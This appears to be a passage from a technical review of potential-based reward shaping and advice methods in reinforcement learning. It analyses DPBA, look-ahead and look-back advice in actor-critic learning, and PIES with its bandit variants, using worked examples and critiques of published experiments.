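Harutyunyan and colleagues criticised adding the advice directly to the reward because it can make optimal policies suboptimal. For instance, an agent that holds the pole perfectly upright receives no bonus for pushing towards the side the pole leans to. The objection also applies to DPBA because it gives the same advice reward on average.

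The grid result is harder to explain because the advice reward there does conflict with the task. Under R + R† with γ = 0.99, the shortest route to the goal is worth about 32, while alternating right and left forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50. The agent that received the advice directly was cycling like this within 100 episodes. By the direct argument, the DPBA agent should eventually have done the same, but it kept going to the goal.

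The likely reason is that Φ had not had time to converge. The direct bonus gives 1 for every round trip from the start. Under DPBA, the two shaping rewards for a round trip almost cancel at first, and the agent gets the full bonus only once the potentials on the loop have fallen to about −50. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, falling halfway takes roughly 700 round trips, and after 100 the loop still gives less than a tenth of the direct bonus. An agent that is already learning to go right and down is unlikely to stay in a loop that long.

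On the two-by-two grid, by contrast, the potentials take only about two round trips to get halfway, because γ is 0.3 and the best β was 0.5, so the bad advice takes full effect almost at once. Behboudian and colleagues do not explain why they chose this γ, but it made the flaw easy to expose.

The learning rate for Q′ may also have protected the 2015 agent. According to the published formula, Harutyunyan and colleagues multiplied this rate by 0.999ᵗ at each training stage t. Even if a stage was a whole episode, the rate would have fallen from 0.05 to below 0.0005 by the hundredth episode. Such a fast decay satisfies their condition that Φ learn faster than Q′, but it breaks the usual requirement that the learning rates sum to infinity. The agent can then stop learning long before its values converge, and here that would have preserved a good early policy.

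These explanations for the grid are inferences that a longer run could test. If they are right, a DPBA agent whose learning rate shrinks more slowly should eventually stop going to the goal on the 2015 grid, even though the expert recommends the right moves.

### Why the corrected method learns slowly

The obvious way to fix DPBA is to keep its shaping reward but choose actions by Q′ + Φ_t. An agent corrected this way found the optimal policy on the two-by-two grid under both good and bad advice. But when a good expert rewarded it for moving towards the goal, it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. This surprised Behboudian and colleagues, who also tried the corrected method on the 20 by 20 grid and on cart-pole, and concluded that it can't speed up learning with good advice.

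They attribute the slowness to a mismatch between versions of Φ. The learned values include shaping rewards calculated from earlier potentials, while the correction adds the latest potential. If the advice is always positive and Φ starts at zero, the potentials of advised actions keep falling. The latest potential is then lower than the earlier ones, so adding it lowers the values of advised actions too much and discourages the agent from taking them.

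The size of this effect follows from the update rules. Let Z(s,a) = Q′(s,a) + Φ(s,a) be the score by which the corrected agent chooses, and let α be the learning rate for Q′. When the agent takes a in s, both parts of the score change. Adding the changes gives

Z(s,a) ← Z(s,a) + α[ r + γZ(s′,a′) − Z(s,a) ] + β[ −R†(s,a) + γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) ]

This holds whenever the next state and action differ from the current ones. The α term is the ordinary Sarsa update for the original task, because the potentials in the shaping reward combine with Q′ to form Z. The β term is the learning step for Φ. The advice therefore affects the agent's choices only through changes in Φ, which are negative at first for an advised action. With R† = 1 and β = 0.1, the first visit lowers the action's score by 0.1.

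Suppose an action ends the episode with no task reward, so its original value is 0, but the expert gives a reward of 1 for it. The table shows the results when both learning rates are 0.1 and all values start at zero. A DPBA agent with plain greedy selection chooses by Q′, and a corrected agent chooses by Q′ + Φ.

| Visits | Φ | Q′ (plain greedy selection) | Q′ + Φ (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
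| 1 | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| 2 | −0.19 | 0.01 | −0.18 |
| 3 | −0.27 | 0.03 | −0.24 |
| 10 | −0.65 | 0.26 | −0.39 |
| 20 | −0.88 | 0.61 | −0.27 |
| 50 | −0.99 | 0.97 | −0.03 |

Without the correction, the action gains a permanent bonus that approaches 1. With the correction, its score returns to the true value of 0, but only after a long dip. If Φ learns much faster than Q′, as the 2015 convergence condition requires, the score falls almost to −1. Because the agent avoids actions with low scores, it might take an advised action only when exploring, so 50 visits could take a very long time.

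The effect is worst in tasks where rewards are rare. On the 20 by 20 grid, a corrected DPBA agent lowers the score of each move right or down as soon as it tries it, while the scores of moves left and up stay close to zero. Its greedy choices therefore lead it back towards the corner where it started. By the same reasoning, bad advice could help the corrected agent early on by lowering the scores of moves away from the goal.

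The learning rates that Behboudian and colleagues selected are consistent with this account, since a lower β makes each negative push smaller. With good advice on the 2×2 grid, the best β was 0.5 for the original DPBA and 0.1 for the corrected version. On the 20×20 grid, they used a β of 0.01 for the corrected agent.

Behboudian and colleagues' identity shows that an agent with exact values of Q′ for its current policy and potential can recover that policy's original values, but it doesn't prove that an agent learning both tables at once will reach the optimal policy. Bahrpeyma has a similar reservation about changing potentials in general. If the potential depends on the learner's own policy or estimates, the invariance theorem holds for a larger process that includes the learner, and does not carry over to the original task. In DPBA, Φ depends on the policy, and under the correction the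 policy also depends on Φ. If Φ settles, its learning steps average to zero and the score Z follows ordinary Sarsa, which seems to have happened on the two-by-two grid.

The potential in corrected DPBA has the wrong sign for look-ahead advice. The 2003 method gives recommended actions positive potentials, whereas DPBA gives them negative ones so that F will resemble R†. With biased greedy selection, this amounts to recommending every action except the recommended ones.

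If the agent learned Φ from R† instead of −R†, the last column of the table would change sign. The advised action would get a bonus that peaked at 0.39 and then faded. The shaping reward would average −R†, which the correction needs because the agent would get the advice through its action selection and the shaping reward would gradually cancel it. PIES, which Behboudian and colleagues proposed as a replacement, also favours advised actions during selection but leaves the reward unchanged. *Policy invariant explicit shaping* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the 2020 paper, links to the code for its experiments, so testing corrected DPBA with the sign reversed should need only a small change.

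## Advice for agents that learn a stochastic policy directly

Sarsa and Q-learning learn action values and derive a policy from them. Policy-gradient methods train the policy itself. The policy is a function, often a neural network, that takes the state and outputs a probability π(a|s) for each action. Training adjusts its parameters θ so that actions that turned out well become more likely. On average, the adjustments follow the gradient of the expected return J:

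∇J = E[ G ∇ log π(a|s) ]

Here ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in θ that most quickly makes action a more likely, and G is the discounted return that followed the action. The simplest such method, REINFORCE, waits until the episode ends and uses the return the agent collected, which is noisy. *The Actor-Advisor* (2019) explains how actor-critic methods reduce this noise by replacing the return with a learned value estimate, called the critic. The policy is called the actor. The critic has to be accurate for the current actor, which keeps changing.

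Adding a term to G that depends only on the state does not change the average gradient. The term pushes up the probability of every action equally, and these effects cancel because the probabilities must sum to 1. A state potential is therefore harmless here too, since it turns G into G − Φ(s). A potential over actions turns G into G − Φ(s,a), and the Φ(s,a) term does not cancel.

### No action values to correct

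Biased greedy selection adds Φ back when the agent compares action values, but a policy network draws an action from its probabilities without comparing them. The critic usually estimates only the value of each state, V(s), so the correction has to happen during training.

Recovering the best policy from learned values is also difficult when that policy is random. Suppose an agent starts in one of two squares that look identical to it. One has the goal on its left and a wall on its right, and the other is the mirror image. An agent that always goes left never reaches the goal from the second square, while one that tosses a coin at every step eventually reaches it from either. At the best policy, left and right are worth the same on average, so even perfectly corrected values would be tied, and the agent could not tell from them that it should choose each action half the time. Xiao and colleagues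 similarly note that with look-ahead advice, a deterministic optimal policy is easy to recover from the shaped values, but a stochastic one is not.

Some random policies avoid this difficulty, including those learned by soft Q-learning. This value-based method maximizes reward plus entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choices are. In its simplest form, the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp Q(s,a). Xiao and colleagues proved that for this method too, shaping with a state potential is equivalent to changing the initial values, provided the agent stores its values in a table. The proof works because adding Φ(s) to every action value in a state raises the state's soft value, log Σ exp Q(s,a), by exactly Φ(s).

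They did not extend the result to potentials over actions, but the agent can correct for these by choosing actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q′ + Φ) and using the same sums to value the next state. In the example where two actions end the episode and are worth 1 and 0.8, soft Q-learning should take the better one 55% of the time. If the better action has a potential of 0.5 and the agent leaves out the correction, it takes that action 43% of the time.

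### Look-ahead advice in REINFORCE

With REINFORCE, the same potential teaches the agent to avoid the better action, which the designer correctly recommended. The shaped returns are 0.5 for the better action and 0.8 for the worse one. If each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of a learned preference, the average gradient for the better action's preference is p(1 − p) times its return minus the other action's, where p is the better action's probability. At p = 0.5, this gradient is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 without advice and 0.25 × (−0.3) = −0.075 with it.

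Xiao and colleagues call this gradient biased. Adding Φ(s,a) back to each return, and subtracting any potential left over at the end of the episode, corrects the bias but gives exactly G, so the agent makes the same updates as it would without advice. A tabular Sarsa agent benefits more from the same correction because it uses Q′ + Φ to choose its actions from the first step, whereas REINFORCE has no value estimates for the advice to influence.

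### Adding the potential back for the actor only

Xiao and colleagues therefore turned to actor-critic learning. Their algorithm trains the critic on the shaped reward and corrects only the actor. Let V̂(s) be the critic's current estimate, kept here in a table for simplicity. With look-ahead advice, the error after each step is

δ = r + γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

and the two updates, with learning rates β and α, are

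V̂(s) ← V̂(s) + βδ

θ ← θ + α[ δ + Φ(s,a) ] ∇ log π(a|s)

(The published algorithm has a minus sign in the critic's update. The convergence proof has a plus sign, which is needed to move the estimate towards its target.)

Xiao and colleagues argue that adding Φ(s,a) makes the actor's gradient unbiased once training has settled. They also argue that before then, adding it doesn't cancel the advice, although it would in REINFORCE. Both claims are right, but the remaining advice is no longer about actions.

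Consider first a critic that has fully learned the shaped values of the current policy. Write Φ̄(s) for the average potential of the actions in s, weighted by the policy's probabilities. Since Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a), averaging over actions gives V̂(s) = V(s) − Φ̄(s). Substituting this into the actor's signal gives

δ + Φ(s,a) = [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ] + γ[ Φ(s′,a′) − Φ̄(s′) ] + Φ̄(s)

The first bracket is the signal that an actor without advice would receive. The second is the next action's potential minus its average, and it averages to zero because the agent draws a′ from its policy. The last term is the same for every action in s, so it also has no effect on average. The advice now contributes only noise, which can be large. For example, if the next action has a potential of 1 or 0 with equal probability, the noise moves the signal up or down by about 0.5 at random.

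Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, give the same calculation for state potentials, where no noise arises. If the critic equals V − Φ, the shaped error equals the unshaped error. They list three conditions for this: terminal states must have zero potential, the learner must handle time limits correctly, and it must not rescale its rewards. Their own agent rescaled its rewards, so the identity held only approximately.

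While the critic is still learning, the actor's average signal for action a is, apart from terms that are the same for every action,

E[ r + γV̂(s′) + γΦ̄(s′) ]

The correction cancels Φ(s,a) exactly, so advice about what to do in s doesn't directly affect what the actor learns to do there. It can only make s look more or less attractive from the states before it. The critic's average update also depends on the potential only through Φ̄. On average, look-ahead advice in this algorithm is therefore the same as shaping with the state potential Φ̄(s), except that Φ̄ changes with the policy.

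Suppose every state has two actions, the recommended one with a potential of 1 and the other with a potential of 0, and the policy initially chooses each with equal probability. Then Φ̄ is 0.5 in every state, so the advice at first gives the agent no guidance apart from its effect at the end of an episode, even if the recommended action is always the best one.

Shaping can still strongly affect an actor while its critic is catching up, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments with state potentials suggest. They trained agents with PPO, an actor-critic method, to cross a small grid with a line of lava. The potential was minus the distance to the goal, and the lava, as a terminal state, had a potential of zero. Halfway along the route, stepping into the lava therefore earned a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. These differences cancel over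 a whole episode, so dying was never the best policy. The researchers predicted that shaping would still cause more deaths early in training. When the potential used straight-line distance, the agents died more than twice as often during that period.

### Look-back advice and the actor

For look-back advice, the error is

δ = r + Φ(s,a) − Φ(s₋,a₋)/γ + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

where s₋ and a₋ are the previous state and action. Xiao and colleagues use δ for the actor without a correction. Their Proposition 3 justifies leaving out the one that might seem necessary, which would add the average of Φ(s₋,a₋)/γ back. Given the current state, that average doesn't depend on the action the agent takes next, so its contribution to the gradient is zero.

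The proof is sound, but it covers only the charge for the previous action. The current action's bonus, Φ(s,a), also appears in δ, and the critic's estimate for s′ includes only an average charge to offset it, as the table's estimates do in one-step Sarsa.

The two-action task from the analysis of look-back advice shows the result. Action a₁ pays 0 and a₂ pays 0.5, both lead to the same state s′, and the designer wrongly gives a₁ a potential of 1. If the actor takes a₁ with probability p, the critic settles at −p/γ for s′ and at 0.5(1 − p) for s. The actor then receives these average signals:

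| Action | Without advice | With look-back advice |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ (worse) | −0.5(1 − p) | 0.5(1 − p) |
| a₂ (better) | 0.5p | −0.5p |

The advice reverses every sign, so an actor that should learn to take a₂ learns to take a₁ instead. The critic can't prevent this because it is already as accurate as it can be.

Many actor-critic methods, including PPO, combine the errors of several steps using a weight λ, as Sarsa(λ) does. In this task, the actor then keeps a fraction 1 − λ of the difference in potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents used λ = 0.95, so they would keep 5% of the difference. Xiao and colleagues' actor uses only the one-step error, so it keeps all of it.

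### What the convergence theorem covers

Xiao and colleagues' main theoretical result, Theorem 1, bounds the gradient of the original return at any point where their algorithm settles:

‖∇J(θ*)‖ ≤ C × (critic's error)

The critic's error is the root-mean-square difference between its estimates and the true shaped values of the final policy, and C is a constant. The theorem makes three assumptions:

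- The critic is a linear function of fixed features of the state.
- The size of ∇ log π has an upper limit.
- Both learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, and the actor's becomes negligible compared with the critic's.

With a perfect critic, the final policy has a gradient of zero under the original reward. No small change to θ would improve the policy to first order, so it may be only a local optimum. The third assumption also gives the critic time to catch up with each policy, and once it has caught up, look-ahead advice has no average effect. Under the theorem's assumptions, the agent is therefore protected from bad look-ahead advice, but good advice eventually stops helping too.

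Xiao and colleagues write out the proof only for look-ahead advice, and the two-action task is a counterexample to the bound for look-back advice. If the potential of a₁ is reduced from 1 to 0.5, both actions produce the same signal, 0.5 + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s), whatever the critic has learned, so the actor's average update is zero throughout training. With the theorem's assumed learning rates, θ settles at finite values, and the actor keeps taking the worse action some of the time. The critic's error shrinks to zero, so the theorem implies a gradient of zero, but at p = 0.5 the true gradient with respect to the preference for a₁ is −0.125.

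For look-ahead advice, the proof treats an action's value as its immediate shaped reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This fails for look-back advice because the next state's value includes an average of the subtracted potentials rather than the potential subtracted for that particular action.

### The puddle grid

Xiao and colleagues tested both forms of advice on a 10 by 10 grid with a puddle across one row. The agent starts in one corner and can move in four directions or jump, which crosses the puddle with a certain probability. Each action gives a reward of −0.05, and reaching the opposite corner gives a reward of 1,000. Rewards are not discounted.

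The two squares next to the goal look the same to the agent. A policy must be random to do well from every square, but the agent always starts in the same corner. From there it can always reach the goal through the same one of these two squares, and make the same last move, without losing any reward. So Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that every optimal policy must be random does not hold here, and the grid does not really test whether advice helps an agent learn a random policy.

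The state potential was higher beyond the puddle than before it. The potential over actions was large for actions that brought the agent closer to the goal. To make the comparison fair, its average over the five actions in each state equalled the state potential. With a jump success probability of 0.2, the agent with look-back advice converged to the goal after about 25 episodes, compared with 125 without advice. The state potential helped slightly. With look-ahead advice, the reward rose faster than with the state potential for a few episodes, but then the rise slowed, and the agent needed about as many episodes to converge as it did without advice.

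Xiao and colleagues suggest that look-ahead advice may mislead the agent when it has a poor estimate of its next action, a problem that look-back advice avoids. An agent that learns from its current behaviour does not need to estimate that action, because it can sample the action before it updates. The randomness from sampling remains, and is the noise term in the calculation above. It slows the actor's learning but does not mislead the actor on average.

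A more basic reason for the weak result is that Φ(s,a) cancels. An untrained policy chooses among the five actions at random, so Φ̄ at first equals the state potential by construction, and look-ahead advice can add only noise. This does not explain the faster rise in the first few episodes, though the policy may have changed enough by then for Φ̄ to differ from the state potential.

The learning rates probably helped look-back advice. The actor's was 0.2 and the critic's 0.001, whereas Theorem 1 assumes that the critic learns faster. If the critic kept a separate estimate for each square, each estimate would have needed about 700 updates to close half the gap to its target. Over 25 episodes the critic could hardly have learned the deductions that follow the bonuses. The actor was therefore responding to almost the raw shaping reward, which is immediately higher for an advised move than for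 any other. If this explanation is right, the actor would have learned bad look-back advice just as quickly.

### Continuous mountain car

The second test used a version of mountain car in which the agent chooses a force a between −1 and 1. The agent loses a² at each step and gains 100 for reaching the top. Until it has found the top, it can do best by standing still at the bottom, and the runs ended either at the goal or motionless in the valley.

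The state potential was the car's position plus 2. The potential over actions was 1 for a push in the direction of the car's velocity and 0 otherwise. The actor and critic were neural networks, and each method had ten runs.

| Method | Runs that learned to reach the goal |
|---|---|
| No advice | 1 of 10 |
| State potential | 2 of 10 |
| Look-ahead advice | 4 of 10 |
| Look-back advice | 10 of 10 |

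Look-back advice was clearly the best. If it were no better than look-ahead advice, a split as uneven as 10 against 4 would occur only about 1% of the time. The difference between look-ahead advice and no advice could much more easily be due to chance, because two equally good methods would differ by at least this much in about 30% of such comparisons.

Xiao and colleagues say the state potential did poorly because the car has to back away from the goal to gain momentum, which the potential discourages. The size of the potential may matter too. The car's position changes by at most 0.07 per step, so the shaping reward from the state potential was never larger than about 0.1, while the advised pushes had a potential of 1. Unlike the grid test, this one did not match the two potentials, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from advising on actions.

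The success of look-back advice also fits the analysis of the withdrawn bonus. As in the 2003 mountain-car experiment, one push hardly changes the car's state, so the critic is likely to spread the withdrawal of the bonus over advised and unadvised pushes alike. The actor then keeps most of the bonus for an advised push. A bonus of 1 offsets the penalty for even the strongest push, so standing still is no longer attractive. This helps because the advice is correct. Xiao and colleagues didn't test misleading advice, so their results can't show whether an agent would recover from it.

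### The 2022 follow-up

*Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* extends the method to several agents that learn together. Its algorithms keep the correction for look-ahead advice, which adds Φ back in the actor's update. But its experiments with nonuniform advice, whose potential differs between actions, all use the look-back form, so they don't test the correction. For the grid and mountain car, the paper repeats the 2019 figures but leaves out the look-ahead results.

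The new experiments cover three tasks in a simulated two-dimensional world. In cooperative navigation, agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In physical deception, they must reach a target landmark without revealing to an adversary which landmark is the target. In predator-prey, they must catch a faster agent. Agents receive rewards only at events such as a collision or an arrival. The uniform advice depends on how close the agents are to their targets. The nonuniform advice also lowers an action's potential in proportion to the angle between the action and the target's direction. A potential that was linear in distance did not work, so the researchers used one that changes more steeply near the target.

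Nonuniform advice gave the highest average scores. In navigation and deception, its lead over uniform advice and no advice grew with the number of agents, and it was large in navigation with six agents. Without advice, the navigation agents did not learn to cover any of the landmarks. In predator-prey, advice made little difference.

The theory does not extend to these experiments. The agents learned with MADDPG, an actor-critic method that stores and reuses past experience. The paper gives this as a reason for choosing look-back advice, since the stored records do not include the next action. Proposition 3 doesn't apply because it concerns actors that output probabilities, while MADDPG's actors output a single action and improve by following the slope of a critic that rates actions. The paper's convergence theorem also doesn't support the claim that look-back advice can't distract the agents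 from their task. The theorem assumes linear critics, while MADDPG uses neural networks, and the proof starts from the look-ahead identity, Q = Q′ + Φ.

### Action-dependent potentials since 2025

Recent policy-gradient work has tended to use potentials over states alone. *PGPO* (2026), a method for training agents on tasks with many turns, estimates a state's potential from groups of attempts that pass through it, and uses the change in potential to evaluate each step. The paper contrasts this with "an arbitrary action-dependent bonus".

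*Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that shaping terms based on actions may change the optimal policy. Its proof adds a term ψ(s,a), such as a scaled action value, directly to the reward at every step. These terms do not cancel, so their sum depends on everything the agent does. The objection is valid for such action bonuses but not for potential-based advice, whose intermediate terms cancel.

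Look-ahead and look-back advice both modify the reward, and look-ahead advice also requires a change to action selection. Bahrpeyma writes in his 2026 review, however, that both forms must modify action selection "rather than the reward" to remain sound. A designer who followed this rule with a policy network would have to apply the advice to the network's action probabilities and leave the reward alone.

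## Adding advice to action selection and letting it fade

An agent that learns action values can use advice without any change to its reward if it applies the advice only when comparing actions. In 2020 Behboudian and colleagues proposed such a method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), to replace DPBA. PIES accepts any advice reward R†. The agent adds the advice to its action values with a weight that falls from 1 to 0, and after that it learns like an agent without advice. Choosing how fast to lower the weight is hard because the best speed depends on whether the advice is good.

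### How a PIES agent chooses its actions

The agent keeps two tables. It learns Q from the task's own reward with the ordinary Sarsa update. It learns Φ from the negated advice reward, −R†, as in DPBA, but it never turns Φ into a shaping reward. When it acts greedily, it takes the action with the highest

Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a)

The weight ξ is 1 in the first episode and falls by 1/C after each episode, so it reaches zero after C episodes. The designer sets C.

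Because Φ adds up −R†, an action that leads to a lot of advice reward has a very negative Φ, and subtracting Φ raises its score. Behboudian and colleagues negated R† only for consistency with DPBA, where the shaping reward needed it. The pseudo-code in their journal version learns Φ from R† itself and chooses by Q + ξΦ, which is equivalent. Combining the negated reward with the plus sign will steer the agent away from the advised actions.

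Suppose again that two actions end the episode, one worth 1 and the other 0.8, and that the expert wrongly gives 0.5 for the worse one. That action's Φ is −0.5, so its score is 0.8 + 0.5ξ. The table below shows what happens with C = 5 if both learned tables are accurate from the start.

| Episode | ξ | Score of the worse action | Score of the better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 |
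| 3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The agent follows the bad advice for three episodes, is indifferent in the fourth and chooses correctly from the fifth.

### Why the weight has to reach zero

Biased greedy selection also adds a term to the action values, but keeps its weight at 1 because the term cancels the −Φ that look-ahead advice leaves in them. A PIES agent learns Q from the original reward, so its values contain no −Φ to cancel. Any advice left in the score distorts it, so the weight must fall to zero.

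The distortion has a simple form. If both tables use the same learning rate α and ξ stays fixed, subtracting ξ times the update for Φ from the update for Q gives an update for the score S = Q − ξΦ:

S(s,a) ← S(s,a) + α[ r + ξR† + γS(s′,a′) − S(s,a) ]

This is the Sarsa update for the reward R + ξR†, so in its first episode a PIES agent chooses actions like an agent that receives the advice directly as extra reward. DPBA with plain greedy selection tends towards the same ranking of actions. But PIES stores the advice separately, so lowering ξ removes part of it from every score at once, whereas an agent with a single table would have to unlearn it one state at a time.

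Even good advice can therefore distract a PIES agent while ξ is high. On the 20 by 20 grid with γ = 0.99, alternating right and left moves forever is worth about 50ξ under R + ξR†, while the shortest route is worth about 0.69 + 32ξ. The loop is therefore better until ξ drops below about 0.04, which takes 97 episodes if C is 100. An agent that rarely tries moving left may not discover the loop in that time.

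### What the guarantee requires

Once ξ is zero, the agent is an ordinary Sarsa learner starting from the table it learned with advice. Sarsa converges from any starting table under its usual conditions, so the advice can't affect the policy the agent eventually reaches. Behboudian and colleagues give this argument in the journal version. They claim only convergence, since the optimal policy can't change while the reward stays the same.

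The usual conditions must still hold after the advice is gone. If the agent's exploration or learning rate has almost vanished by then, the agent cannot correct a bad policy. A designer who shrinks exploration, the learning rate and ξ over the same period can therefore lose the guarantee in practice, even though ξ reaches zero as required.

A long schedule also uses up training time. Bad advice delays a PIES agent for about C episodes, however large the advice rewards are, but those episodes may be long. On the 20 by 20 grid, advice that kept the agent away from the goal for 100 episodes of 10,000 steps would use up a million training steps.

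Advice that leads to a second-best result may do more lasting damage. Suppose the advice takes the agent to a nearby exit with a small reward. When the advice ends, the agent has learned positive values for that route, while the actions that lead to a larger, distant reward still have values of zero. It then keeps taking the nearby exit until random exploration reaches the larger reward, which could require dozens of unlikely moves in a row. The guarantee still holds in the limit, but the agent may not learn the optimal policy in any reasonable time.

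Good extra rewards can also leave an agent dependent on them. Forbes and colleagues tested a modified PIES agent on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and found that it did well at first but declined as the weight approached zero, and never recovered.

### Tests with good and bad advice

Behboudian and colleagues compared PIES with plain Sarsa and with corrected DPBA, which adds the current potential back when choosing actions. On the 2 by 2 grid, the PIES agent found the optimal policy under bad advice. Under good advice it learned only slightly faster than Sarsa, because Sarsa needs very few episodes there. On the 20 by 20 grid and on cart-pole, where they tested only good advice, PIES learned faster than both other methods. The journal version adds mountain car, also with good advice, and reports the same outcome.

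They chose C, along with the learning rates, by trying several values and keeping those with the best learning curve.

| Task and advice | Runs | Values of C tried | Best C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 grid, bad advice | 50 | 5, 10, 20, 50 | 5 |
| 2×2 grid, good advice | 50 | 5, 10, 20, 50 | 50 |
| 20×20 grid, good advice | 50 | 50, 100, 200, 300 | 100 |
| Cart-pole, good advice | 30 | 50, 100, 200, 300 | 200 |
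| Mountain car, good advice | 20 | 200, 300, 400, 500 | 500 |

These tests support the claim that PIES can use good advice where corrected DPBA can't. The evidence about bad advice is weaker, because it comes from a grid on which the goal is never more than three moves away, so an agent that drops the advice finds the goal by chance almost immediately. On the 20 by 20 grid, it would have to find the goal from 38 moves away, perhaps with a table that favours the wrong moves. The formal guarantee also doesn't strictly cover the larger tests, because Behboudian and colleagues kept the exploration rate at 0.1 on the 20 by 20 grid, so the agent never became fully greedy, and on cart-pole and mountain car the agents shared estimates between similar states.

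The comparison with Sarsa also slightly favours PIES, because on the larger grid PIES has 64 possible settings (four values each for two learning rates and C) and Sarsa has four. A designer with a new task would have to search those settings, which could take more time than the advice saves.

### The problem of setting C

On the small grid, the best schedule for good advice was ten times as long as the best one for bad advice. These were the longest and shortest schedules that Behboudian and colleagues tried, so the real difference may be larger. A designer who knew which schedule to use would already know whether the advice was good, and could discard it if it was bad.

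The journal version includes learning curves for several values of C on the small grid. With good advice, the choice of C made almost no difference. With bad advice and C = 50, the worst choice in the range, the agent learned more slowly but still reached the optimal policy soon after the advice ended. The bad-advice test used only the small grid, so it is unknown whether this holds for larger tasks.

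Good advice does not always need the longest schedule either. On the 20 by 20 grid, the expert recommends a correct move almost everywhere, yet the best C was 100, the second-lowest value tried. One possible reason is the loop of right and left moves, which makes the advice conflict with the task while ξ is high. Another is that the agent had already learned the route after 100 episodes and no longer needed advice.

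### Letting the agent test the advice

*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) replaces the fixed schedule with a decision the agent makes before each episode. The agent follows either its own values Q or the advice values Φ for the whole episode, with some random exploration in both cases. It now learns Φ from R† without the negation. After each episode, it records the return from the task's own reward and uses these records to choose which values to follow next.

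This is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines ("arms") with unknown average payouts. Standard solutions assume that the averages stay fixed, but here they change because the agent is still learning. Advice that leads to a mediocre result can outperform Q in the early episodes, and a standard method will then keep following the advice and give Q too little chance to improve.

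Satsangi and Behboudian propose three rules:

- Lazy PIES follows each table with probability one half until the average return under Φ is lower than the average under Q. It then drops Φ for good.
- Racing PIES also alternates at random, but drops Φ only when an optimistic forecast of its future returns is lower than a cautious estimate for Q.
- UCB-PIES follows whichever table has the higher optimistic forecast in each episode, and never drops either. (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound".)

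The forecasts come from a small neural network that fits the past returns of each table. Its weights can't be negative, so it can only predict that returns will stay level or rise. A margin for uncertainty makes the prediction optimistic, and this margin shrinks as the agent gathers more episodes.

Lazy PIES is simple, but as Satsangi and Behboudian describe it, the rule has no minimum number of trials, so one unlucky episode at the start could make the agent discard good advice. They accept that a bad sample can eliminate a good expert but expect this to be rare. Racing PIES is much more cautious. Its margins assume returns between 0 and 1. At 95% confidence for each bound, if the forecast for Φ is 0.1 below the past average for Q, the agent needs about 740 episodes with each table before it drops the advice.

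Both rules always keep Q, and Satsangi and Behboudian base their claim of policy invariance on this. If the advice is worse than what the agent can learn for itself, the agent should eventually drop it and become an ordinary learner, as it does under PIES. Under UCB-PIES, the agent never drops the advice completely, because the margin for the neglected table keeps growing slowly. The agent will therefore keep returning to bad advice, but less and less often.

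The forecasts rest on two assumptions that Satsangi and Behboudian call strong. The expected return from each table must never fall with practice, and it must not depend on how often the agent uses the other table. The second assumption conflicts with the purpose of the method, because advice speeds up learning by letting the agent improve Q with the experience it collects while following Φ. The margins are also valid only if successive forecasts are independent, but the network makes them from largely the same data. The forecasts are therefore better treated as a rule of thumb than as proper confidence bounds.

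### Results of the bandit version

The first test isolated the decision as a choice between two arms. One gave an average reward of 0.5. The other's reward started at zero and rose by 0.01 each time the agent chose it, up to a ceiling of 0.05, 0.25, 0.75 or 0.95. With the highest ceiling, choosing the improving arm throughout 1,000 episodes would give a total reward of about 900, against 500 for the constant arm. Over ten runs, UCB-PIES identified the better arm in all four cases. An ε-greedy player stayed with the constant arm and did poorly when the ceiling was high. UCB-PIES without the restriction on the network's weights also did worse, because a few low returns in a row could make it forecast a decline.

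The second test was a 20 by 20 grid with a reward of 100 at the goal and a penalty of 0.1 per step. Good advice rewarded moves towards the goal, adversarial advice rewarded the opposite moves, and a third kind led the agent to an easier exit with a reward of only 5. With good advice, all three rules learned faster than an unadvised agent. Lazy PIES stopped following adversarial advice at once, while the other two were slowed a little before they recovered. With the third kind of advice, the ε-greedy player got stuck at the easier exit. UCB-PIES escaped it and found the goal almost as quickly as the unadvised agent, and Racing PIES took longer.

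The agents on this grid started with optimistic values. That probably helped them abandon the easier exit, since an agent whose values started at zero would have had less reason to look further.

In the remaining tests, the agents used deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a neural network. The advice rewarded an agent for copying the actions of an expert, another network that had already learned the task. On cart-pole, all three rules beat an unadvised agent, and UCB-PIES learned fastest because it mostly followed the expert. On the video game Pong, Satsangi and Behboudian tested only UCB-PIES, to save computing time. It needed fewer episodes than the unadvised agent, but used the two sources about equally because copying the expert did not reliably win the game.

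Satsangi and Behboudian's experiments show that an agent can learn whether advice is worth following, including on a larger grid than the one used to test bad advice in 2020. They did not compare their rules with PIES on a fixed schedule, so the gain over a moderately good guess at C is unknown. Their bandit method is also somewhat less flexible than PIES, because it accepts or rejects the advice for a whole episode, while a PIES agent weighs advice against its own values at every step. The bandit agent therefore cannot follow advice in the half of a task where it is right and ignore it in the half where it is wrong. Satsangi and Behboudian suggest that future work make the choice separately for each state and action.

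### Earlier methods that bias action selection

Before PIES, *Heuristically accelerated Q-learning* (Bianchi, Ribeiro and Costa, 2004) added advice to action selection by using a heuristic function H to influence a Q-learner's choice of actions. According to Behboudian and colleagues, the agent updates H during training from its current Q-values, and a separate weight controls H's influence. A PIES agent instead learns Φ from the expert's rewards, independently of Q.

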